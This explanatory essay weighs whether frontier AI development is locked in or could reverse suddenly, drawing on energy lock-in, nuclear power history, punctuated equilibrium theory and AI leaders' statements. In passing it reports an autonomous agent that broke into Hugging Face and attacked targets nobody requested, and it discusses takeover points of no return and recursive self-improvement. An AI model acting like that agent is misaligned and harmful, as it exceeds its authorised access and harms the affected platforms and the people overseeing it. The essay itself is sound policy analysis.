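# Sudden political reversals and the claim that AI's course is locked in

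## What "locked in" and "sudden reversal" mean

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of the day. Several of them aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Some people inside and outside the industry believe that nobody can now stop or redirect this effort. A common reply is that governments have defended a policy for decades and then dropped it within months or a few years, as they did with nuclear testing and ozone-depleting chemicals.

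At the end of 2026 the United States had put few limits on frontier AI. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) described a voluntary accord between President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies, and a Congress with many AI bills but no consensus on which ideas could become law. The dispute is over whether this lack of limits shows that AI's course is locked in.

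### Locked in

A course of events is locked in when no politically available action could stop or substantially redirect it. The point of no return is the moment this becomes true, whether or not anyone notices. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied this idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover*. For him, the date that matters is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system. If he is right, the fact that owners can still shut down today's AI systems does not show that AI's course is open.

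Energy researchers use "lock-in" in a weaker sense. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a review of why economies keep burning fossil fuels, uses it to mean a strong inertia in which early advantages, returns that grow with scale, and habit make an existing system increasingly hard, but not impossible, to leave. The review cites estimates that the world's existing power plants will emit 98 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each plant runs for 20 years, 307 billion at 40 years and 578 billion at 60. These estimates cover the same plants and differ only in when people decide to close them. Anyone who claims that AI's course is locked in, in the strict sense, has to show more than this kind of inertia.

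### Technical, economic and political lock-in

AI's course could be locked in politically, economically or technically. A change of policy can end political lock-in and can override economic lock-in at a financial cost, but it cannot undo technical lock-in.

Technical lock-in comes from what people already know and have released. Researchers cannot unlearn a published method, and a company that has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall the copies. But this lock-in doesn't necessarily extend to future, more dangerous models. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier research and training need large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to restrain AI. He also says a long halt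 would be hard to sustain, partly because it is difficult to verifiably restrict research into algorithms. If better algorithms let small groups build frontier systems with few chips, technical lock-in would extend to future models.

Economic lock-in comes from money already spent, revenue that investors count on, and customers who have built their work or habits around a product. According to Seto and colleagues, an owner whose plant closes early loses the capital cost not yet paid off and the profit not yet earned. Owners who face such losses fight to keep the plant open. Praveen Agrawal, head of lender OakNorth's Indian arm, told NDTV in *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* that data-centre capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028, even if the Democrats who had just won the US midterm elections imposed curbs. Investors were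 less sure. After the vote, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 9.3% in a day and its competitor AMD lost 17.3%, which NDTV attributed to fear of closer political scrutiny. Share prices move for many reasons in a day, but investors who thought politics could not affect the industry's growth would have had little reason to sell on an election result.

A government willing to bear the cost can strand such assets or compensate their owners. The loss might be smaller than with a coal plant, since a data centre meant for training larger models can still run existing ones for customers. Dependent customers may be harder to compensate. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users because the public liked it.

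That example comes from a reader's comment on *AI timelines and points of no return*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. The exchange concerns a central question about political lock-in, the condition in which no coalition is both able and willing to stop. The essay proposes a "soft" point of no return, after which people could still turn AI systems off in theory but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. The commenter objected that will is absent now but may appear and vanish again, and asked in what sense this is a point of no return. The essayist replied that will can also run out permanently, once institutions are "so captive" that no independent will to govern is left.

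Both have a point, and together they show that a claim of political lock-in must name a mechanism that would keep political will from forming, because its absence today doesn't show that it will always be absent. Seto and colleagues describe a possible mechanism in energy policy, where the firms that gain most from existing rules use their gains to shape the next rules, which enrich them further. AI companies may already be in such a loop. Yet some people inside them seem to want a way out. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi quoted the writer Ruxandra Teslo on a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among those who create AI. She said some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. That is one person's impression of her acquaintances. If it holds more widely, then part of what looks like unwillingness is a lack of coordination,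 and a government could provide that coordination.

### Sudden reversal

A sudden reversal happens when policy turns, within months or a few years, against what those in power had defended. A quick response to a shock need not be a reversal. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the American response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Congress passed a large education act in less than a year, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. The shock greatly increased spending on science that the United States was already funding. An alarm about AI could likewise speed up the technology if people took it as a sign that a rival was ahead.

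A reversal can also move away from restraint. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential". According to the AI Now Institute, in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later, and the government's own account of AI changed about as fast. The institute calls the earlier consensus superficial, so this was a change in declared positions more than in binding law.

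In each reversal, a slow build-up came before an abrupt decision. According to Seto and colleagues, German support for renewable energy began in the 1970s, gained political backing after the Chernobyl nuclear accident and early parliamentary reports on climate change, and grew quickly once a law gave investors an incentive to build. The build-up also helps to explain why the same shock has different results in different places. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, France invested aggressively in nuclear power, and nuclear's share of its electricity rose from 25% to 75% between 1980 and 2012. In Britain, which faced the same embargoes, the share rose from 12% to 19%. Seto and colleagues attribute such differences to the institutions and interests already in place, and they advise people who want change to have legislation ready for the "usually brief and unpredictable moments" when it can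 pass.

American AI policy has seen some build-up but, so far, no decision. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee. If Congress passed it after another incident, most people would date the change to the week of the vote, although Lieu and Moran had written the text months earlier.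 Bills often die in committee, so a build-up doesn't prove that a decision will follow.

### The argument from past reversals

The reply to those who think AI's course is locked in runs as follows.

1. Policies that looked fixed have reversed abruptly.
2. Observers at the time often did not foresee the reversal.
3. AI policy shares the features that made those reversals possible.
4. So the present lack of restraint is weak evidence that AI's course is locked in.

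A few clear historical cases are enough to show that such reversals have happened. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), explains why observers fail to foresee revolutions. In his account, people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then lose its support when events that are unimportant in themselves make the opposition look slightly larger. Kuran argues that the revolution then looks inevitable in hindsight because it exposes conflicts that people had kept hidden. He told the online magazine Persuasion that only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin was assuring an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

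This only partly supports the claim about foresight. Kuran writes about regimes that people fear to oppose, whereas critics of AI in democracies speak freely. The nearest parallel to his hidden dissenters may be the AI developers whom Teslo described. Lists of surprises also leave out the years in which observers expected no upheaval and were right.

The argument depends most on the claim that AI shares the relevant features of past reversals, and that claim is the easiest to attack. The case for it is that AI has critics in both American parties, draft bills, and several authorities that could act, including Congress, the states and a treaty conference. The case against it is that the technology moves faster than legislatures, and a country that stops may fear that its rival will not. Someone who thinks these differences are decisive can accept the account of every past reversal and still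 reject the conclusion.

The current lack of restraint is only weak evidence that AI's course is locked in. If the course is locked in, a lack of restraint is certain. If it is open, a lack of restraint is still likely, because policies that later reverse tend to look firm until shortly before they do. Suppose, for illustration, that there would be no restraint at this stage 80% of the time if the course were open. Someone who began at even odds and then learned that there is no restraint should move only to odds of 1 to 0.8, or a probability of about 56% that the course is locked in. This argument does not affect other evidence for lock-in, such as the incentives of rival states or the spread of technical knowledge.

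### The weak and the strong conclusion

Some people conclude from this argument only that we aren't justified in being confident that AI's course is locked in, while others draw the stronger conclusion that a reversal is likely.

The four steps support only the weak conclusion. The strong one requires knowing how often policies that look fixed do reverse, and a collection of reversals can't show this because it omits the policies that stayed as they were. In energy, Seto and colleagues found that deliberate efforts to leave an entrenched system are "more likely to fail than succeed".

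Carlsmith cautiously holds the weak conclusion. He thinks that people anchor too hard on the politics of the moment and that political will, which he calls the first bottleneck, might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. He finds strict domestic regulation "decently likely (though by no means guaranteed)" and is much less hopeful about agreement between countries. Phil Aroneanu is closer to the strong conclusion. He directs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns for a halt to all frontier AI development and is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. He told the Associated Press that the "let it rip" position on AI is already untenable and will "break dramatically" when it breaks. He is an advocate whose campaign strategy relies on this forecast.

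The weak conclusion matters in practice even if no reversal ever comes, because it gives a reason to prepare the means of stopping before anyone has decided to use them. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic policy analysts, quotes and disputes this statement in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), arguing that a global pause is not a viable way to govern AI.

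### Three views and where they part

The first of three views in this dispute is that AI's course is already set. Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* gives a moderate version, in which markets, militaries and the spread of knowledge have "largely settled" that the race will continue, but governments can still influence how states and companies run it. The second view is that a policy that looks fixed can change abruptly. It rests on punctuated equilibrium theory, in which the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones describe policy as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of large change. The third view is that shocks do happen but seldom bring the change people hope for. *Shocks, institutional change, and sustainability transitions* (Johnstone and Schot, 2025) observes that a shock sometimes leads to a radical departure, while at other times the existing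 system adapts and carries on.

These views part over rivalry between states, the power of industry, the strength of public opinion, and timing.

Whether rivalry locks in AI's course depends on whether each state does best by racing regardless of what the other does. If so, a change of heart in one government achieves little. Carlsmith doubts that AI has this structure. When a race carries a serious risk of extinction, a state that expects its rival to hold back may do best to hold back too, and a state that assumes its rival will race can cause the race.

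People disagree about whether AI companies have become too rich and too useful for governments to overrule. Governments eventually restricted the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals and cigarettes, but neither industry had persuaded a president that national power depended on it.

Public opinion matters through its salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes or actions, as distinct from which side they favour. Even strong public feeling has to work through institutions. For example, Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

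The comparison with earlier reversals is weakest on timing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Some experts believe that superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027, according to Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*. Other forecasters put it decades away. A reversal in 2030 would be sudden by historical standards, but if Hinton is right, it would come too late.

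## The view that AI's course is already set

Some people who say that nobody can stop AI are glad, and others are frightened. Both groups rely on much the same arguments, and many of their statements, read closely, are only predictions that nobody will stop it.

### Those who welcome the course

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most complete statement of this view in *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that the future course of civilisation has, roughly speaking, "already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers delay the water but don't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

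Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They add that AI that does a whole job will outcompete AI that only helps a worker, because it can multiply without needing more people.

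They also argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They therefore treat nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them, as the relevant precedent.

The cases of simultaneous invention show that a useful idea rarely depends on one inventor. They are much weaker evidence about a project that needs a huge stock of specialised chips and that a government is trying to prevent. No government was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible. Someone who wants ten more years for safety research would count a ten-year delay as a substantial change of course, so AI's course may not be locked in even if they are right about where its development ends up. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies can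 speed up some technologies relative to others. Jan Kulveit objects on LessWrong that the argument ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

Sam Altman holds this view less firmly than his best-known sentence suggests. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", a claim that Fortune (2025) reported was hotly debated on social media. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing returns. But in the same essay Altman asked society to decide the broad limits on how people may use AI. In September 2026 he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

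American officials who reject limits on AI usually cite China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country can't have a moratorium on AI "because then we will lose our edge to China". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump's version: "whoever wins AI wins". Johnson means that the country shouldn't have a moratorium, not that it is unable to have one, and he added that companies that want to slow down should do so. He and Trump are among the people who could impose limits, so their refusal helps to explain why there are so few, but it doesn't show that limits would fail.

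### Those who fear it

In 2023 and early 2024, Geoffrey Hinton repeatedly said that it was too late to stop AI. He called a six-month pause "utterly unrealistic", Fortune (2023) reported, and told David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that it was "far too late". MIT Sloan reported a milder version of his view, that stopping might be rational but expecting it was naive, partly because companies and countries compete. In February 2024 he told a Toronto conference that slowing AI was no longer feasible because the economic incentive to speed up was too great, according to Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*.

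By September 2026 Hinton had joined the calls for a slowdown (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). He called it "foolish" to keep developing such systems before people understand how to live with them (Tom's Guide, *We would have been better off never developing it*). "My gut is that we’re still in control," he said in an interview that TechRadar summarised in *It might be that we would have been better off*. The economic incentive he blamed in 2024 had not gone away, so if it had made a slowdown impossible then, it should still have done so in 2026. Hinton had probably been forecasting what people would choose, and then changed his forecast.

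Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved in a similar way, though not as far. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company did not build it, he wrote, others would do so nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The most he thought possible was "a slight moderation". Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace", because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

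In November, Amodei (2026) still described a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would substantially redirect AI's course, so by the definition used here Amodei no longer thinks the course is locked in. He also has a stake in the answer, because Anthropic is currently winning the race he wants to regulate, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards.

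Others remain pessimistic about slowing AI. Chebaro, in the newspaper column *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, calls the industry "too big to fail and too big to slow down". The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concluded from Trump's refusal that a slowdown "ain’t happening". Alberto's forecast is about what one president will do, and another president could make it false.

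One way to tell whether someone means that AI will not be stopped or that it cannot be stopped is to ask what would happen if the American president and Congress both wanted to stop it. Someone who thinks AI would then stop is claiming only that political leaders won't choose to stop it. Someone who thinks it would continue anyway is claiming that it cannot be stopped, and has to explain what would keep it going. The arguments below are attempts to explain this.

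### The race between states and between firms

The situation Amodei described in January is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one state, where higher numbers are better. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
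| State holds back | 3 (3) | 1 (−0.4) |
| State races | 4 (2) | 2 (0.4) |

Leaving aside the numbers in brackets for now, racing earns a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. A promise to hold back doesn't help, since each side would gain by breaking it. An enforcer could change the payoffs by punishing whoever broke the promise, which is why Amodei's point about the lack of any "meaningful enforcement mechanism" matters.

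The numbers in brackets include a 20% chance that a race, by one side or both, ends in a catastrophe that leaves each side with −6. A state that races alone now expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. It should still race if its rival does, since racing then gives it 0.4 and holding back gives it −0.4. Both racing and both holding back are now stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, holding back together becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. Carlsmith has this structure in mind when he doubts that AI is a prisoner's dilemma.

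The value of leading alone matters just as much. If it were 2.5 instead of 4, racing against a restrained rival would be a mistake even with no risk of catastrophe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

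If the argument is sound, it establishes political lock-in between states, because each government could stop its own companies but none would have a reason to. It establishes much less about firms inside one country, because a government can bind them all at once. Amodei expects a common legal framework to handle the race between firms. He also thinks export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build more carefully. So even on his account, a leading state could slow down somewhat, though rivalry limits how far.

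The strongest evidence against the argument would be a state holding back when it could have pulled ahead, or rivals accepting inspections that would expose cheating. Neither has happened on frontier AI. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, finds it odd that China hasn't tried to slow AI research, since its government readily uses force against things it considers harmful. If he is right about the Chinese state, it could change course quickly once its leaders saw AI as harmful. Altman's endorsement of pacing is some evidence against the view that firms act only to win the race, but an endorsement requires little sacrifice. A company giving up a lead while its competitors kept going would be better evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead, though this is the company's own account.

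### Increasing returns and path dependence

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a technology can become entrenched without being the best one. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but each buyer who adopts a technology makes it more valuable to the next.

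Suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value, and a buyer who likes B values it 5 units above A before counting adopters. While A's lead is smaller than five adopters, this buyer still chooses B. Once the lead reaches six, the buyer chooses A. From then on everyone chooses A, and the lead can only grow. Which technology gets such a lead first may depend on which buyers happened to arrive early. To bring this buyer back to B, a government would have to offer a subsidy of more than 1 unit when A leads by six, and more than 95 when A leads by a hundred. This is path dependence, in which even small early events shape which options are affordable later.

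Arthur traced such returns to high set-up costs, learning through use, the advantages of doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. All four apply to AI. A data centre costs a great deal before it serves its first customer. Companies learn from how people use their models, software developers build on the models that others already use, and investors fund whatever they expect to win. Altman describes something like this as a "flywheel" in which the economic value of AI pays for more infrastructure.

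Paul Pierson, a political scientist, applied the idea to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He described the loop that Seto and colleagues later traced in energy, where those who benefit from existing rules shape the next ones. He added that politicians facing an election dislike accepting burdens now for benefits that arrive later, and that constitutions often make existing rules hard to change. Each round of the loop makes the next reversal harder. Amodei calls AI's version of this "the trap", in which there is so much money to be made that even simple measures are hard to pass.

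This argument would establish economic lock-in, and also political lock-in if the beneficiaries became strong enough to block every coalition against them. It also fits poorly with Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity will build roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses. In Arthur's model, early choices decide the outcome, and a small push at the right time would have led to a different one. Pierson thought that a path becomes harder to leave over time, but not that it is permanent.

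Evidence against entrenchment would include customers switching away from AI products cheaply, or a legislature passing a costly limit that the whole industry opposes. Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois are only weak examples of such a limit, since Anthropic supported them and they mostly require companies to disclose what they do.

### Capital, revenue and the stock market

However much investors have already spent on data centres, they should abandon the next one if they expect it to lose money. Expected revenue keeps development going, and profit matters even more, because a profitable company can pay for its next model without outside funding.

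Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026, according to Karpf, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also advertising a total addressable market of about $30 trillion, close to the yearly output of the American economy. A total addressable market is what a seller could earn if every possible customer bought, not a forecast. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps some application companies together earning about $3 trillion a year in a world with powerful AI. Two profitable quarters don't show that this will happen, but they do suggest that the leading developers are becoming less dependent on investors' patience, which makes one way AI could have slowed without government action less likely.

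The stock market also makes it politically harder to limit AI. The Associated Press reports that Trump sees AI as an engine of the American market. When share prices already include years of expected AI growth, any serious limit lowers them as soon as investors expect it to take effect. Savers lose money at once, while nobody sees the disaster that the limit prevents. Data centres add to the pressure against limits. Amodei says they already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, and he blames this alignment of interests for the government's "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI".

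All this would be economic lock-in, and the dependence could reverse. If AI shares crashed because revenue disappointed, the industry would lose money for new models and much of its influence over politicians. An AI disaster would probably hurt share prices too, so investors don't always gain from speed. The clearest evidence against this argument would be a government that imposed a limit and kept it after the market fell.

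### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Hinton said in 2024 that releasing big models this way "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics shop. He argued that people with bad intentions could retrain the models for harmful purposes.

This is the best example of technical lock-in, though it applies to future models only if small groups can train them too. Amodei comes close to saying they can when he writes that powerful AI almost emerges "spontaneously" from the right combination of data and computation. Yet he also wants to hold back authoritarian states by denying them chips, which would be pointless if computation were easy to get. In 2024 Hinton proposed that regulators stop companies from releasing the biggest models, so he too thought governments could limit the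 spread.

The argument would be much weaker if open models kept falling further behind the frontier, or could keep up only by using as many chips as the leaders. If a small group matched the best systems with modest equipment, restraining the large companies would no longer be enough.

### AI's growing share of AI research

In 2025 Altman called AI's contribution to its own development "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early stage of AI that designs better AI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by mid-2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. Glenn Lockwood quotes an earlier estimate by Amodei that AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation builds the next on its own.

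The fear is that better models will speed up research, the research will produce better models sooner, and each round will leave governments less time to respond. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. This loop could lead to the point of no return that Kokotajlo describes. Of all the arguments, this one comes closest to showing that AI cannot be stopped, because beyond some point a change of political will would make no difference.

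It doesn't show that this point has passed. People still decide how many chips the AI systems doing the research get and whether to train the model they design. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warns that people could lose control to self-improving AI, has urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, Common Dreams reported. Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the research. If coding gets much faster while experiments still wait for chips or for human judgement about what to try, the loop will be slower than the amount of code AI writes suggests. The argument would be weaker if AI took on more of the research while progress stayed at roughly the same pace, or if companies obeyed a legal limit on automated research.

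## The view that a policy which looks fixed can change abruptly

Each argument for lock-in identifies a force, such as profit or rivalry, that looks too strong for governments to resist. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) starts from industries that had looked just as strong and then lost their hold on policy. It was the proposal for the book that brought punctuated equilibrium theory into the study of public policy. It uses records of press coverage and of Congress to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and air transport, and covers civilian nuclear power most fully. Baumgartner and Jones wrote that Americans in 1955 were convinced nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and that two decades later they were just as sure it was dangerous.

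### How a policy monopoly forms and breaks

The theory starts from the limited attention of government leaders, who can concentrate on only a few of the thousands of issues a government deals with. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that governments cope by leaving most issues to small communities of specialists, who work out of public view. These specialists bargain over details, so policy changes slowly. Large changes tend to come when an issue moves from them to the president and Congress as a whole.

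A policy can also reverse without anyone changing their values, because officials' attention is limited. If a policy promotes growth but harms human rights, their decision may depend on which effect they are thinking about. When their attention shifts, they can make the opposite choice.

A community of specialists becomes a policy monopoly when one interest dominates the community and a widely accepted policy image supports it. American nuclear power had such a monopoly after 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to develop reactors. According to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), its members were the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), the government itself created the policy image by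 promising lower bills, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. Once the public accepted this image, its attention declined and experts settled the details.

While a monopoly holds, negative feedback protects it. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this to a thermostat, which turns up the heat when the temperature falls. Pressure from one side brings counter-pressure from the other, and policy stays roughly where it was. In the nuclear case, residents opposed reactors planned for Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City. The commission's staff indicated that the licences were in doubt, and the utilities withdrew. Both local disputes ended and national policy continued, but the campaigns left behind networks of activists who distrusted the commission.

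From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists talked about danger and secrecy, and the policy image began to change. In the 1950s people argued about how far the government should encourage nuclear power, according to the Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*. By the 1970s they were arguing about plant safety, radioactive waste and the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses.

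A new image of an issue changes policy only if some body with authority acts on it. Opponents who lose in one venue can try another, and the American system offers many. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland won in a federal appeals court, which ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to write its own study of a reactor's environmental effects. Licensing stopped for 18 months. James Schlesinger, whom President Nixon appointed to chair the commission that August, helped decide against an appeal. He then told the industry not to expect the commission to fight its political battles.

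Feedback now turned positive, meaning each change made the next more likely. The ruling gave environmental groups new ways to contest reactors. In 1972 the commission opened hearings on emergency systems for cooling reactor cores. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Activists accused the commission of hiding its own engineers' doubts, and the publicity damaged its credibility. Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975. Two years later Congress abolished the joint committee and passed its powers to committees less friendly to the industry.

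Institutions like these outlast the excitement that created them, so policy settles into a new equilibrium. Benson found that utilities which received a construction permit before the Calvert Cliffs ruling had waited an average of 14 months, while those that applied after it waited an average of 33 months.

### Reactor orders before Three Mile Island

Figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* suggest that American nuclear expansion ended before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, although many people date its end to the accident.

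| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |

In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, US utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Orders had already fallen by more than 90% from their peak. The reversal therefore began before the accident, though the accident may have helped to make it last, since utilities ordered no reactors from 1979 to 2003.

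The same figures count against a purely political explanation. Orders rose for two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and began to fall only in 1974. According to a 1974 report in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of that year because their finances were worsening and they expected less demand for electricity. Benson quotes Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer from Ohio, who thought nuclear power had "collapsed under its own weight" and compared the activists to gnats flying around a giant's head.

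Politics and economics probably combined to cause nuclear power's decline, since a long wait for a licence costs more when a company is short of money. Benson found that reactors waited longer for an operating licence where state governments took a larger part in the proceedings. He doesn't claim that this participation caused the delay, and he notes that waits were already growing in the late 1960s. If nuclear power declined only because it faced political hostility and a weak market at the same time, it is a poor guide to AI, whose leading developers have fast-growing revenue.

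The reversal was also incomplete. The number of reactors with full operating licences rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 12.5% to 19%, because utilities finished many plants they had already begun. Cairney writes that by the time public opinion turned, the policy was too far along to reverse easily. A government that turned against frontier AI might face the same problem with data centres under construction.

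### Friction

Baumgartner and Jones later put more weight on friction to explain why policy moves in jerks across many subjects and countries, not only in nuclear power (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*). Some of this friction is mental, because officials have to notice a problem, make sense of it and think of a solution. Some is institutional, such as the large majorities that some laws require.

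A simple version of the model needs three quantities. Let s be the new pressure for change in a given year, P the pressure that has built up so far, and C the threshold at which pressure overcomes friction. The response R in year t is then:

P(t) = P(t−1) + s(t)

R(t) = 0 if P(t) is below C

R(t) = P(t) if P(t) reaches C, after which the built-up pressure returns to zero

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Two governments face the same pressure, but one has a threshold of 5 and the other a threshold of 10.

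| Year | New pressure | Response, threshold 5 | Response, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A government without friction would respond every year by exactly the amount of new pressure. Doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 gives half as many responses, each twice as large. For the government with the higher threshold, the same new pressure of 3 has no effect in year 3 but brings a response of 12 in year 6. An observer in year 5 would have seen only inaction, just as they would if the government's policy could never change.

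The model assumes that pressure never drains away, but people do lose interest. If 2 units drained away each year, neither government in the table would ever respond, because the pressure would never rise above 3. Cairney discusses this problem through the work of Anthony Downs, who argued in 1972 that the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what a solution would cost, and moves on. For AI, much therefore depends on whether public concern from one alarm lasts until the next, so that the pressure builds.

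### What budgets show

Researchers can test these ideas on budgets, because governments set them every year and measure them in the same unit. If officials adjusted smoothly to many separate pressures, yearly changes in spending would follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones. Friction should instead produce many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than a normal curve would have. Statisticians call these extra extremes fat tails.

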